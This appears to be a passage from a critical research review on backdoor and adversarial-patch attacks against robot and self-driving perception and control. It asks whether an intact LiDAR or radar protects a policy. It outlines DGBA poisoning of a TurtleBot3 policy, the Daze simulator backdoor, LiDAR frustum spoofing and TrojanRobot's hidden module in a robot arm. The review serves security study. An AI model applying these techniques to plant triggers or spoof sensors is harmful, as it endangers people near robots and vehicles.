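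A short history of states made a larger difference. On 20 longer tasks, a design that passes the state straight to the part of the network that generates actions scored 28.2% with only the current state and 39.0% with the last eight states. It scored 30.8% with eight copies of the current state, so most of the benefit came from seeing how the state had changed. Much longer histories, of up to 96 steps, made performance worse on tasks that need precision.

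Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the state changes the action. They ran each trained model twice on the same image, with the state on and off, and compared the difference between the two actions with the correction needed to match the expert's action. In the design just described, the state's effect was 17% as large as the needed correction with one state and 38% with eight. The cosine between the effect and the needed correction also rose from 0.08 to 0.27, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

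The influence of an untouched sensor is therefore partly a design choice. A history also gives the network the information needed to notice when the arm has moved 10 centimetres but appears still in the image. Zhao and colleagues did not alter the camera images, so their results don't show whether the network learns to notice such a mismatch. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single training run for each design.

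### Blurred cameras and intact radar

Experiments on self-driving cars provide more direct evidence, because researchers have attacked one sensor while leaving another intact. Most of these experiments test a perception system rather than a policy. The perception system uses sensor data to identify and locate nearby objects, and separate software determines how the car drives.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, which measures distance and speed using radio waves. Two detect objects, and three estimate the distance to each point in the image. The test data came from nuScenes, a large set of recordings from real drives.

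The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time. They distorted the camera images in eight ways: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the effect of an extra lens in front of the camera. They distorted the radar's measured points in three ways. The camera distortions severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, even at moderate strength. The radar distortions did less harm, especially to object detection.

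Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the way these systems combine data. A camera supplies a value for every pixel, whereas radar returns only a few scattered points, so the networks take most of their features from the image. They also filter the radar points, match them to objects in the image and give doubtful ones less weight, so a false radar point often has little effect. This also limits how much correct radar points can help when the image is wrong.

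Image blur and displaced radar points can't be compared on a common scale, so part of the gap may come from the choice of distortions. The study is good evidence that intact radar doesn't make up for a badly degraded image. But none of the distortions was optimised against a particular network, so the study doesn't show how much worse a purpose-built patch would be. It also measured only perception, not whether a car would drive differently.

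### A patch against cameras combined with LiDAR

LiDAR supplies far more points than radar, and in many fusion systems it contributes more than the camera. One version of the detector BEVFusion has a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.227 with the camera alone, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. Random noise in the LiDAR data also hurts these fusion systems much more than random noise in the images.

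These figures come from Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, who then attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone. Their explanation resembles the corridor example. A fusion network extracts features a₁, a₂, … from the image and b₁, b₂, … from the LiDAR data, and each combined feature c is a weighted sum of them. If a patch changes a₁ by Δ, the combined feature becomes

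c′ = c + w₁Δ,

where w₁ is the weight of a₁. Correct LiDAR features stay in the sum, but they don't cancel the added term. The attacker uses the network's gradients to find a pattern for which these added terms, over many features, lower the detection scores of real objects.

Cheng and colleagues first find which parts of the image are vulnerable. They optimise a mask to cover as little of the image as possible while the altered pixels still hide the objects. For four of the detectors, the vulnerable areas lay mostly on the objects themselves. For the other two, both versions of BEVFusion, they extended over the whole scene, including empty road.

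A patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the road, seven metres ahead of the car, therefore worked only on the two BEVFusion detectors, reducing mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. The scores of the other four detectors changed by less than 2%. The BEVFusion detectors are probably vulnerable because they process the image with a transformer that combines information from distant parts of the picture. When the researchers retrained one of them with a network that works more locally, its vulnerable areas shrank toward the objects.

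A one-square-metre patch on the back of another vehicle worked against all six detectors. The vehicle's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the study's detection threshold of 0.3, while detection of other objects was unaffected. With the camera-only detector used for comparison, the score fell from 0.955 to 0.095. On average, LiDAR did little to help the fusion systems detect the patched vehicle, even though the vehicle's shape was clear in the LiDAR data.

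This is the clearest case of noise tests and attacks giving different results. In the noise tests, the camera appears to be the less important sensor and a poor target, but random errors mostly cancel while optimised ones add up, as in the earlier example with LiDAR distances. Low sensitivity to camera noise is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would respond to a camera attack, and high sensitivity to LiDAR noise doesn't show that good LiDAR data will outweigh a patched image.

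Each patch was also tested under conditions that suited it. Cheng and colleagues made the road patch from the first half of a recording in which the car waits at a traffic light, then tested it on the second half. In a separate distance test, a larger road patch lost nearly all its effect at ten metres.

For their physical test, the researchers printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it, then substituted these photographs for the front-camera images in 30 frames of the recording. They kept the LiDAR data from the original recording and did not drive a car. The average detection score for the people was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. In a driving simulator, the patch reduced the average precision for pedestrians from 0.457 to 0.184, but the researchers again measured detection rather than the car's response.

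### False LiDAR points in line with a real car

In the reverse case, the attacker leaves the camera alone and uses a laser to add false points to the LiDAR data. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested simple attacks that put a car-shaped cluster of points in an empty place. Three of the four fusion detectors reported the false car less than about 5% of the time, because the camera showed nothing there. The exception, EPNET, reports many false objects even without an attack.

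An untouched camera thus gave protection, at least until the attacker took account of what it measures. A single image shows an object's direction but not its distance, since a car twice as large and twice as far away would look the same. A car's outline in the image therefore fits any position inside a long pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A section of such a pyramid is called a frustum. In the frustum attack, the attacker places the false points inside it, behind or in front of the real car, so the camera's correct detection seems to confirm them.

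Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on recordings of real traffic, with 2 to 200 false points placed from 10 metres in front of a car to 30 metres behind it. They tested three LiDAR-only detectors and the four fusion detectors. Nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away could be used to create a false object. In one example, 20 false points placed seven metres behind a car made the detector report the car at the false position, despite 238 genuine points on the car itself.

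"Nearly every one" means that at least one combination of number and distance worked, not that nearly every attempt did. An attacker on the road wouldn't know the best combination in advance. But the attack needs no knowledge of the detector, and it doesn't require precise placement, since a random cluster worked about as well as points copied from a real car.

Because a single false detection might not affect driving, the researchers also tested a tracker, which links detections over time and rejects those that don't fit a plausible movement. They injected ten clusters over two seconds, each a little closer than the last. The tracker accepted eight and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another case, five clusters over one second made a car ahead seem to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up.

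Only one experiment followed an attack through to the driving commands. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded a simulated drive by Baidu's Apollo driving software, added false points to the recording, and ran Apollo on the altered data. Apollo detected a nearby object that did not exist and issued commands to brake to a stop in its lane, which the researchers then replayed in the simulator. The false points were set before the car responded to them, so the experiment shows that the attack can trigger emergency braking, but not whether an attacker could keep the points lined up as the car slowed.

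## The TurtleBot3 experiment with a printed floor patch

Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a TurtleBot3's policy, laid the trigger on the floor as a printed sheet, and recorded what the robot did while its LiDAR continued to measure distances correctly. The tests on car perception systems, by contrast, measured what the software detected and hardly ever where the car went. The TurtleBot3 study has two public versions, from January and May 2026, which report the same results but explain them differently.

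The robot drives through an indoor space with static obstacles and must reach a fixed goal within a time limit without hitting anything. A convolutional network extracts features from the 84 by 84 camera image, and a two-layer network combines them with the 36 LiDAR distances to produce the speed and turning rate. The policy has no memory and receives no goal coordinates, so it must steer using only the current image and distances. The camera delivers about three images per LiDAR scan, so the policy receives the same distances with several successive images. At top speed, the robot moves about 3 centimetres between scans.

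The May abstract lists LiDAR and odometry as signals the attacker cannot control. The policy in the experiment doesn't read odometry, so of the two, the results cover only LiDAR.

### How the attacker plants the backdoor

The diffusion-guided backdoor attack (DGBA) starts from a policy that already navigates well, which Huang and colleagues trained with PPO in the Gazebo simulator. The attacker fine-tunes this policy for 200 iterations on a mixture of clean and poisoned steps. Neither stage of training uses the real robot. The attacker then prints a patch and lays it on the robot's route.

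At each poisoned step, the attacker pastes a patch into the lower part of the image and trains the policy to respond with a chosen command. The four target behaviours are turning right, turning left, driving straight toward an obstacle, and stopping. The objective on the poisoned steps is the average of

ℓ( π(x̃_t, s_t), a_target ),

where ℓ scores how well the policy's output matches the target command. The LiDAR distances s_t stay as the simulator produced them. On the clean steps, the policy goes on learning with ordinary PPO.

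Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add visual triggers to a small fraction of the training data, and cannot change the network's architecture, the reward or the LiDAR data. Their method, DGBA, needs more access than that. PPO learns from observations, actions and rewards, so an attacker who edited only the images could not indicate which command the policy should prefer. TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets solve this by altering rewards, and the strong versions of the first two also force actions. DGBA adds a second training objective, which requires control of the training code, so the realistic attacker is whoever does the training. Kiourti and colleagues had the same kind of attacker in mind for the strong version of TrojDRL, and gave the examples of outsourced training and pretrained models from public websites.

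### Choosing which steps to poison

The attacker poisons only 5% of the steps and picks them by their advantage, a quantity that PPO computes anyway. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value network V, which estimates the total future reward the policy will collect from the current situation. The advantage of step t is

A_t = R̂_t − V(o_t),

where R̂_t is an estimate, based on the recorded run, of the total reward that actually followed. Kiourti and colleagues describe the advantage as how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation.

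Suppose the robot approaches a chair and the value network expects a future reward of 10. If the robot steers past and collects 10.5, the advantage is 0.5. If it turns too late, hits the chair and collects only 3, the advantage is −7. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It does this by maximising the average of

min( r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

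where r_t is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here ε is a small constant of the algorithm, and clipping r_t stops a single update from changing the policy too much. Within that limit, the influence of a step grows with the size of its advantage, whether positive or negative. DGBA therefore ranks the steps by |A_t| and poisons those at the top. With batches of 2,048 steps, that makes 102 poisoned steps per batch. If each of the 200 iterations uses one batch, the total is about 20,000, roughly the number that TrojDRL needed for its Atari games, although as a share of training it is 200 times as large.

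BadRL (Cui et al.) had already picked the steps where the target action would do the most harm. The advantage is easier to obtain than BadRL's score, but it does not depend on the target action. For example, if the target action is a right turn, a late swerve to the left can have a large advantage in a place where the right turn would do no harm.

DGBA trains the poisoned steps on their own objective, which it does not weight by advantage, so a poisoned step counts the same whether its advantage was 0.5 or −7. The fact that steps with large advantages dominate PPO's updates is therefore not a good reason to poison those steps. Selecting them may still help, because large advantages probably occur near obstacles and at turns, where the robot's choice matters most. The attacker will put the printed patch in a similar place, so training would cover the situations in which the trigger has to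 work.

### Generating patches and imitating the camera

DGBA does not settle on one pattern before training. It uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. During training, the attacker takes a clean patch p₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

p_k = √ᾱ_k · p₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

In this formula ε is an image of random noise, not PPO's clipping constant. As k rises, ᾱ_k falls and the patch gradually disappears into the noise. The network receives p_k, the step number k and the current camera image, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new patch, the attacker starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in 20 steps. Different starting noise gives a different patch, so fine-tuning exposes the policy to a family of patches, and it learns to give the same command for all of them.

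The noise-prediction objective trains the generator only to produce patches like those in its training data. Huang and colleagues train the generator alongside the policy, but this objective does not reward a patch for making the policy output the target command. The generator also has no access to the LiDAR distances, so it can't adapt the patch to them.

The generated patches measure 16 by 16 pixels. The attacker enlarges the chosen patch to 128 by 128 pixels for printing, which adds no detail. A pattern this coarse should survive printing and a cheap camera better than the fine patterns of many adversarial patches.

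Each patch also goes through random changes that imitate real imaging. The brightness and contrast each vary by up to 30%, and in a quarter of cases a noisy rectangle covers part of the pattern. The main text also mentions rotation and perspective warping, but the appendix lists only brightness, contrast, occlusion and scale. The change of scale doesn't affect how much of the image the patch covers, because the software resizes the patch by a factor between 0.6 and 2.2 and then returns it to 16 by 16 pixels. Shrinking the patch to about 10 pixels wide and enlarging it again blurs it, while enlarging it first leaves it almost unchanged.

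According to the appendix, the policy trained on a square patch of constant size in a fixed region of the image. A square sheet on a real floor looks like a trapezoid to the camera, and it grows and moves down the image as the robot approaches. The backdoor had to tolerate these differences to work.

### Results on the physical robot

Huang and colleagues compared DGBA with TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets. Each attack could poison 5% of steps, and all used the same network and augmentation. For each attack, they laid a printed trigger on the route and repeated the run from random starting orientations. They also repeated the comparison with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an older algorithm that caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. The table shows success rates in per cent.

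| Method | PPO, clean success | PPO, attack success | TRPO, clean success | TRPO, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1 | – | 93.4 | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 43.9 |
| BadRL | 87.3 | 57.0 | 88.2 | 46.5 |
| SleeperNets | 88.7 | 21.3 | 87.9 | 11.9 |
| DGBA | 89.1 | 83.5 | 90.7 | 76.3 |

The January version attributes the generally lower attack success under TRPO to that algorithm's robustness, but this doesn't explain why TrojDRL's success rate rose by more than nine points.

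Neither version states the number of trials. If 83.5% is a plain share of trials, there must have been at least 79, because no smaller number gives a fraction that rounds to 83.5%. With 100 trials per method, the 95% margin of error on that figure would be about 7 percentage points, and chance could not plausibly explain DGBA's 26.5-point lead over BadRL. With 20 trials per method, the same lead would be borderline significant. Confirming the two-point drop in clean success, from 91.1% to 89.1%, would take several thousand trials per policy, so the data can't show whether DGBA harms normal driving slightly or not at all.

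Even a count of successes and trials would help. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), which tests physical triggers on robot arms, reports results such as 10 successes in 10 trials. A reader can work out from this count that the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Repeating the trials would not show differences between training runs, which can be very large for backdoors. When Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets against earlier attacks, they trained each policy with three random seeds. On a car-racing game, BadRL's attack success rate averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so it evidently worked in some runs and failed in others. Huang and colleagues report no seeds or intervals. If they trained one policy per method, a different seed might have changed the order of the baselines.

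The tables also leave the clean policy's attack success rate blank. That figure would have been useful, because a robot sometimes does what the attacker wants even without a backdoor. The January version describes the patch as lying in front of an obstacle, and a robot going around it might turn left half the time and right half the time. If the trials were split evenly among the four target behaviours, and any turn in the target direction counted, a policy with no backdoor could score about 25%. SleeperNets scored 21.3% and 11.9%, so its trigger may have had no effect. The real base rate depends on how strictly Huang and colleagues judged a turn.

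However, no plausible base rate comes near 83.5%. The experiment shows that a real robot can receive correct distances from a working LiDAR and still carry out a command tied to a sheet of paper on the floor. The robot ran in a closed loop after training entirely in simulation, and the result held for two training algorithms. Including an untouched sensor in the observation therefore does not guarantee protection against a backdoor. The attack also met a stricter standard than most attacks on robot arms, because the robot had to perform a particular behaviour and not merely fail.

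The attacker trained the policy to respond to the patch, so the experiment is not evidence about honestly trained policies. It also doesn't show that the policy used the LiDAR readings and the patch overrode them, because the policy may have made little use of those readings even without the patch. The runs with the straight-ahead command are the most informative here, because the LiDAR measures the obstacle that the robot is about to hit. Huang and colleagues show photographs of one such run that ends in a collision. However, their tables give only one rate per method, averaged over four behaviours, and the rate for the straight-ahead command could be much lower.

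### Removing one component at a time

Huang and colleagues also tested versions of DGBA with one component removed, or with more poisoning, again on the physical robot and with PPO.

| Version | Clean success (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% of steps poisoned | 89.1 | 83.5 |
| One fixed patch in place of generated ones | 86.0 | 43.4 |
| No imitation of real imaging | 88.5 | 56.7 |
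| Random steps poisoned | 90.2 | 51.6 |
| 10% of steps poisoned | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| 15% of steps poisoned | 81.6 | 89.4 |

Removing any one component lowers the success rate by 27 to 40 percentage points. The three losses add up to more than the full method's success rate, so the components must depend on one another. For example, a well-chosen step may help little if the policy then fails to recognise the printed patch. With 100 trials per version, the difference between 51.6% and 56.7% could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which of those two components matters more.

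Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 15% adds less than one percentage point to the attack success rate and lowers the clean success rate by almost six points. The robot then fails nearly one in five clean runs, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

The fixed-patch version matters most for the argument about untouched sensors, because Huang and colleagues present the family of patches as a way to handle varying LiDAR readings. But the comparison used only one fixed patch, and some patterns can be easier for a camera to detect than others. Tests with several fixed patches, including some drawn from the generator, would have shown how much of the 40-point drop comes from the loss of variety.

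### Two explanations for the same numbers

In January, Huang and colleagues blamed the control stack for the three baselines' poor results. They concluded that safety-constrained control on real robots greatly weakens backdoors developed in simulation, but that DGBA remains effective under it. In May, they blamed the untouched sensors, arguing that varying LiDAR readings make a fixed trigger unreliable. Some sentences in the May text differ from the January text only in the cause given. For example, they first attributed SleeperNets' 21.3% to visual variability and control filtering, and later to variations in the observations.

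No reported experiment isolates either cause. Huang and colleagues did not run the robot with the control stack switched off or hold the LiDAR readings constant while the image changed. They also do not report attack success rates in the simulator where they trained the policies. The baselines' near-perfect scores come from other tasks, mostly Atari games, so a backdoor that scored 21.3% on the physical robot may have lost most of its effect in the transfer from simulation, or the policy may never have learned it.

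The control stack is an unlikely explanation. It receives only a command and the LiDAR distances it uses for the emergency stop, so it treats two backdoored policies alike if they issue the same command in the same place. It could favour DGBA only by magnifying a difference in the commands the policies issued. For example, suppose a stack averaged commands over time. If a weak backdoor responded to the patch in three images out of ten, the smoothed turn would be 30% of the intended one, while a backdoor that responded in every image would produce the full turn.

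The stack in this experiment doesn't appear to do even that much. Apart from the emergency stop, it mainly limits speed and turning. Its upper speed limit is the top speed that ROBOTIS, the manufacturer, gives for this model, so that limit doesn't slow the robot down.

The LiDAR explanation is more plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why DGBA does better. The training steps already contain many different LiDAR readings, and the attacker pairs them with a fixed trigger just as with a generated one. A policy that sees one pattern with 20,000 sets of distances has ample opportunity to learn to ignore the distances when the pattern is present. Changing the pattern adds variety to x but not to s. Selecting steps by advantage might even narrow the range of s, if the robot is close to obstacles in most of the chosen steps. In that case, the LiDAR readings near a patch on open floor could be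 ones that the policy had seldom seen together with a trigger.

The two inputs also vary together on the physical robot. Starting from a different orientation changes both the distances when the robot reaches the patch and the angle and size at which the camera sees it. If the attack then fails, the unusual distances and the unusual view are equally plausible explanations.

A simplified policy shows how closely the two can be linked. Suppose the robot turns right whenever the sum of a camera term and a LiDAR term exceeds 0.3. The LiDAR term ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, depending on where the obstacles are. When the patch is clear in the camera image, the camera term is 1.0, so the sum is at least 0.4 and the robot always turns. When the patch is unclear, the camera term is 0.5 and the sum ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so whether the robot turns depends on the LiDAR reading. Someone who examined only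 the failures would find that they depend on the LiDAR, even though a stronger response to the patch would prevent all of them.

This may be the best defence of the May explanation. Varying LiDAR readings could well determine which runs fail, and training on a family of patches could help by making the camera term larger and steadier. DGBA would then be better described as a way of making the visual trigger more recognisable than as a way of dealing with uncontrollable sensors. The January version attributes the fixed patch's failure to viewpoint, lighting and background texture, which are all properties of the image.

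The baselines may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to the sensors. When Rathbun and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated car with a LiDAR, SleeperNets reached 100%, TrojDRL 86.7% and BadRL 70.6%, whereas on the TurtleBot3, BadRL came first and SleeperNets last. The simulated car's trigger was in the LiDAR data, so the two tests differ in the respect that interests Huang and colleagues, but they also differ in other ways.

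The simulated policies chose from a short list of actions, whereas the TurtleBot3 policy outputs a continuous speed and turning rate. SleeperNets rewards the policy for choosing the target action but never forces it to. A policy that is still exploring will often try the target when there are only five actions, but it will almost never output an exact continuous command. The attacker therefore has to decide how close a command must be to earn the reward, and a strict rule would leave the policy with almost no rewarded examples. DGBA avoids this problem because its objective pulls the output directly toward the target command.

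SleeperNets is also sensitive to its settings. In Rathbun and colleagues' own tests on the car-racing game, its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on two constants that control how strongly it alters the rewards. A poorly tuned version could score 21.3% on any robot. BadRL's original form generates a separate trigger for each image, which a printed sheet cannot reproduce, so the floor patch was not quite the attack that Cui and colleagues had tested.

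Direct training toward the target command doesn't fully explain the result either. DGBA with one fixed patch was also trained this way, but it scored 43.4%, below BadRL's 57.0%. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the complete DGBA method works much better on this robot than the three baselines as Huang and colleagues implemented them. Several differences between the methods could be responsible.

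### Does a family of patches reduce the variance?

The May version offers a mathematical reason for preferring many patches to one. Let ℓ_p(s) be the attacker's loss when the policy sees patch p together with LiDAR readings s, so that a low loss means that the attack works. A fixed trigger always gives the loss of its one patch. With a family of patches, the loss at each s is an average over the family, E_p[ℓ_p(s)]. Huang and colleagues state that the second varies less as the LiDAR readings change:

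Var_s[L_sto] ≤ Var_s[L_det],

where L_sto is the loss with a random patch from the family and L_det the loss with a fixed one. As they define them, both losses are already averages over s, so neither would vary with s at all. The inequality makes sense only if it refers to the loss at each s.

A version of it is then true. For any policy and any family of patches,

Var_s( E_p[ℓ_p(s)] ) ≤ E_p[ Var_s(ℓ_p(s)) ].

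The variance of the averaged loss is no larger than the average of the individual patches' variances, because one patch may do badly with readings that suit another, and averaging cancels some of this variation. But the average of the individual variances describes a typical fixed patch, and an attacker who wants a fixed patch will look for a good one.

An example with two patches and two sets of LiDAR readings shows the difference. Patch A works fairly well with both sets, while patch B works perfectly with the first and fails with the second.

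| Patch | Loss with readings 1 | Loss with readings 2 | Mean loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.0625 |

The mixture's variance of 0.0625 is below 0.125, the average for A and B, as the true inequality requires. But it is above A's variance, which is zero, so the claim that random patches always reduce the variance relative to a fixed patch is false. The mixture's mean loss is also higher than A's, so an attacker who had both patches would use A.

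A mixture of patches can have a lower variance than any of its members. If patch C has losses of 0 and 1 on two sets of readings and patch D has losses of 1 and 0, each has a variance of 0.25, but an equal mixture has a loss of 0.5 on both sets and therefore zero variance. The attacker gains nothing from this, because the mean loss is 0.5 in all three cases. Low variance is not a sensible goal by itself, since a patch that always fails also has zero variance.

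The larger difficulty is that Huang and colleagues drew a single patch from the generator, printed it and used it for repeated runs, so the robot never faced the mixture. In the example, the robot would meet only A or only B, and if it met B, the attack would fail whenever the second set of readings came up. The printed patch also can't change with the camera image, as the generated patches did in training. The inequality compares losses under the same policy, so it doesn't apply here.

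Any benefit from the family must therefore come from its effect on the policy during training. If the policy sees only one exact pattern, it can learn to rely on a detail, such as a bright corner, that disappears under a different lamp. Training on thousands of related patterns with the same target command forces it to respond to something they share. The robot's camera distorts the printed patch, and the varied training makes the distorted image more likely to resemble something the policy has seen. Image networks are ordinarily trained on varied examples for the same reason, which would apply equally to a robot with no LiDAR.

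It fits the drops to 43.4% with one fixed patch and to 56.7% without the random changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, since both cuts reduce the variety of the policy's inputs. The same tolerance could also make the attack easier to discover. A policy that responds to a family of patterns may also respond to a doormat or a dropped leaflet that resembles them, and people are likely to inspect a robot that suddenly turns at a doormat. DGBA's clean success rate shows no sign of such mistakes, but Huang and colleagues describe those runs only as runs without the trigger patch, so the floor may have been bare.

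## Other attacks tried on physical robots

The attacker behind the floor patch had to control the victim's training code. Daze, another backdoor attack, requires control only of the simulator in which the victim trains. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who releases a robot simulator with the attack hidden inside it. Many simulators only receive actions and return the next state, and the victim's own code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change rewards, and so can't use TrojDRL, BadRL or SleeperNets.

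### How a simulator can plant a backdoor

In about 1% of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the policy's observation. If the policy responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It removes the trigger, shows the same scene again and lets the policy choose normally. If the policy responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for several steps. Rathbun and colleagues call the robot "dazed" during these steps.

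The further the command is from the target, the longer the daze lasts. Suppose a robot is waiting at a crossing when the trigger appears. Its wheel speeds range from −1 to 1, and the target action is full speed ahead, (1, 1). If the robot stays still, (0, 0), each wheel speed is 1 away from the target, and with the settings in the paper the simulator drives it at random for eight steps. It might roll into the crossing, so its expected total reward is, say, 150. If it commands full speed, nothing happens and its expected total reward is still 200. The policy therefore learns to command full speed whenever the trigger appears. It doesn't learn that this is dangerous because the command is harmless in training, but on the real robot nothing intercepts it.

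The method relies on random actions being bad for the robot. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy π reasonable if, in every situation o,

V_π(o) > average over random actions a of Q_π(o, a).

V_π is the policy's expected reward if it carries on as usual, and Q_π is its expected reward if it first takes action a. They assume that for every policy that is not reasonable, some reasonable policy does better in every situation, so acting at random is never optimal. They then prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present (or, with continuous commands, an action within the attacker's tolerance). They also prove that such a policy is optimal at the original task when the trigger is absent.

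The assumption, taken literally, fails if the choice of action makes no difference in even one situation, such as the moment before an unavoidable collision. This probably matters little in practice, because the daze lasts several steps and only some of them need to be harmful. A larger limitation is that the theorems concern optimal policies, which training may not find. The theorems also don't establish that a policy will detect the trigger through a real sensor.

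In simulation, policies trained with Daze chose the target action in 92% to 98% of triggered situations on three standard control tasks with continuous commands. Policies trained with a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous commands did so in 0% to 7.5%. Both attacks used the same fixed trigger, a flag added to the observation, and Daze worked well even though the simulated robot's other readings varied freely. This makes it more likely that SleeperNets failed on the TurtleBot3 because of that robot's continuous commands rather than its LiDAR.

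### Trials on a TurtleBot2 and a Fetch

Rathbun and colleagues moved policies trained with Daze onto two physical robots. In the first task, a TurtleBot2 had to wait at a small intersection until a second TurtleBot2 had crossed or turned off. The target action was to drive forward at full speed. In the second task, a wheeled robot with an arm, called a Fetch, had to carry a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The target action was to drive forward while turning sharply left. The trigger in both tasks was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling.

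The researchers give no success rate for the hardware, only videos and plots of the velocities from two runs of each task, apparently one with the trigger and one without. With the trigger in view, the TurtleBot2 accelerated forward and almost never turned. The Fetch drove forward in both conditions. Without the trigger, it varied its turning to keep the ball balanced, but with the trigger it turned left nearly all the time. In one video, the TurtleBot2 begins to stop for the other robot, but when the trigger comes into view, it continues forward and hits that robot. The Fetch spins into a wall and drops the ball.

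Each policy's only input was a stack of eight images from a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view. Because the attacker controlled the only sensor, the trials did not test whether an untouched LiDAR or odometry would have helped. They do show that measuring distance does not by itself protect a policy, since the attack worked even though the camera measured the foam shape correctly.

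Rathbun and colleagues say that, as far as they know, this is the first RL backdoor to transfer to real robotic hardware. That claim is doubtful, because their paper dates from February 2026 and Huang and colleagues had released the first version of the TurtleBot3 study in January. The two studies complement each other, since one tests a robot with an untouched sensor and the other uses an attack that needs far less access to the training process.

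A corrupted simulator can also make a policy worse without any trigger. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) tests attacks on collision meshes, the shapes a simulator uses to work out when objects touch. In 360 trials with a Franka arm and three real objects, grasping policies trained on corrupted meshes did worse on all three objects than policies trained on correct ones. The researchers gave the arm each object's position instead of having it find the object with a camera, so the trials tested whether bad grasps carry over to hardware, but not how a policy uses its sensors.

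### An earlier patch for navigation, tested only in simulation

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, designed a patch to attack a robot that searches a home for a named object. The attacker sticks the patch on that object. They used the weights of the robot's object detector to optimise the pattern over many viewpoints, then adjusted the patch's transparency to make it less noticeable. They suggest printing the patch on transparent film, but they did not print one, and they tested the attack only in the Habitat simulator.

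The patch lowered the average success rate from 94.85% to 72.46%. Success fell from 100% to 60% when the target was a television but didn't change when it was a bed. Chen and colleagues describe running 100 episodes for each type of object, which would give whole-number percentages, but their figures include 93.75% (15 out of 16) and 78.57% (11 out of 14). The groups were probably much smaller than 100, so the differences between objects may partly be due to chance.

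With the patch on the television, the detector missed it in 98% of the test views, yet the robot still found it in 60% of runs. A robot moving around a room sees an object from many angles and may need to detect it from only a few. A detector's failure rate on separate images can therefore greatly overstate an attack's effect on navigation.

### A hidden module in a robot arm

*TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack on a physical UR3e arm with a camera. In the arm's software, GPT-4-turbo breaks an instruction into steps, a vision-language model finds the objects in the camera image, and fixed routines move the arm. The attacker, who might be a contractor that builds the system, inserts another model between GPT-4-turbo and the vision-language model. When the inserted model detects a trigger object, such as a yellow CD, it changes the list of objects to find. "Put the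 rubbish in the bin" can become "put the bin in the rubbish", or the arm can receive a target that the user never mentioned.

The researchers gave the arm 18 instructions, three times each, with each of four object finders. The average attack success rate was 17% for a version that used a small fine-tuned model and 35% to 56% for three versions that used GPT-4o with a hidden prompt. The same three versions reached 86% to 90% in simulators.

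Most of this gap may come from the arm's unreliability rather than from the trigger. Even without an attack, the physical arm completed only 59% of its tasks, and an arm that often fails at the user's task will also often fail at the attacker's. With the best object finder, the arm completed 89% of normal tasks, and the version of the attack that substitutes a new target succeeded 83% of the time.

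TrojanRobot adds little evidence about attacks on sensors, because every camera image was genuine and the attack altered the object list in software. Only the trigger object and the arm's movements were physical. An attacker with access to that software could change the instructions at any time, so the trigger mainly lets someone in the room choose when the attack happens.

### Steering a wheeled robot by hand

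*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the later studies to the TurtleBot3 experiment. The robot was an iRobot Create 3, and its policy used camera images and the robot's position. The attacker altered only the images. Unlike the TurtleBot3 policy, this one was trained without tampering.

The researchers used the policy's weights to make four patches in advance, one for each direction: forward, backward, left and right. Each patch pushes the policy's planned movement in its direction on average. During a run, a person watches the robot and holds down a key to choose a patch, which software pastes over a quarter of each image. The patches shifted the plan in the intended direction in 75% to 97% of test images, depending on how the policy generated its actions. The person can correct the errors as they happen. Four operators each made ten attempts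 to drive the robot to a place the attacker chose, and all 40 attempts succeeded.

Correct position readings did not prevent the takeover. In a related simulated block-pushing task, the patches worked about equally well whether or not the policy received the position. The physical robot's LiDAR was connected only to an emergency stop, which can prevent a collision but won't stop the robot from driving to the wrong place when its path is clear.

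Although the robot was physical, the patches were inserted digitally into its camera stream. Someone standing nearby could not switch between four patterns that each stay fixed in the robot's view. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) has the same limitation. The researchers drove a robot and flew a drone outdoors and inserted altered images into the software that works out position from the camera. This increased the position errors, which they measured against GPS. They used GPS only for this measurement, although it could also have exposed the false positions.

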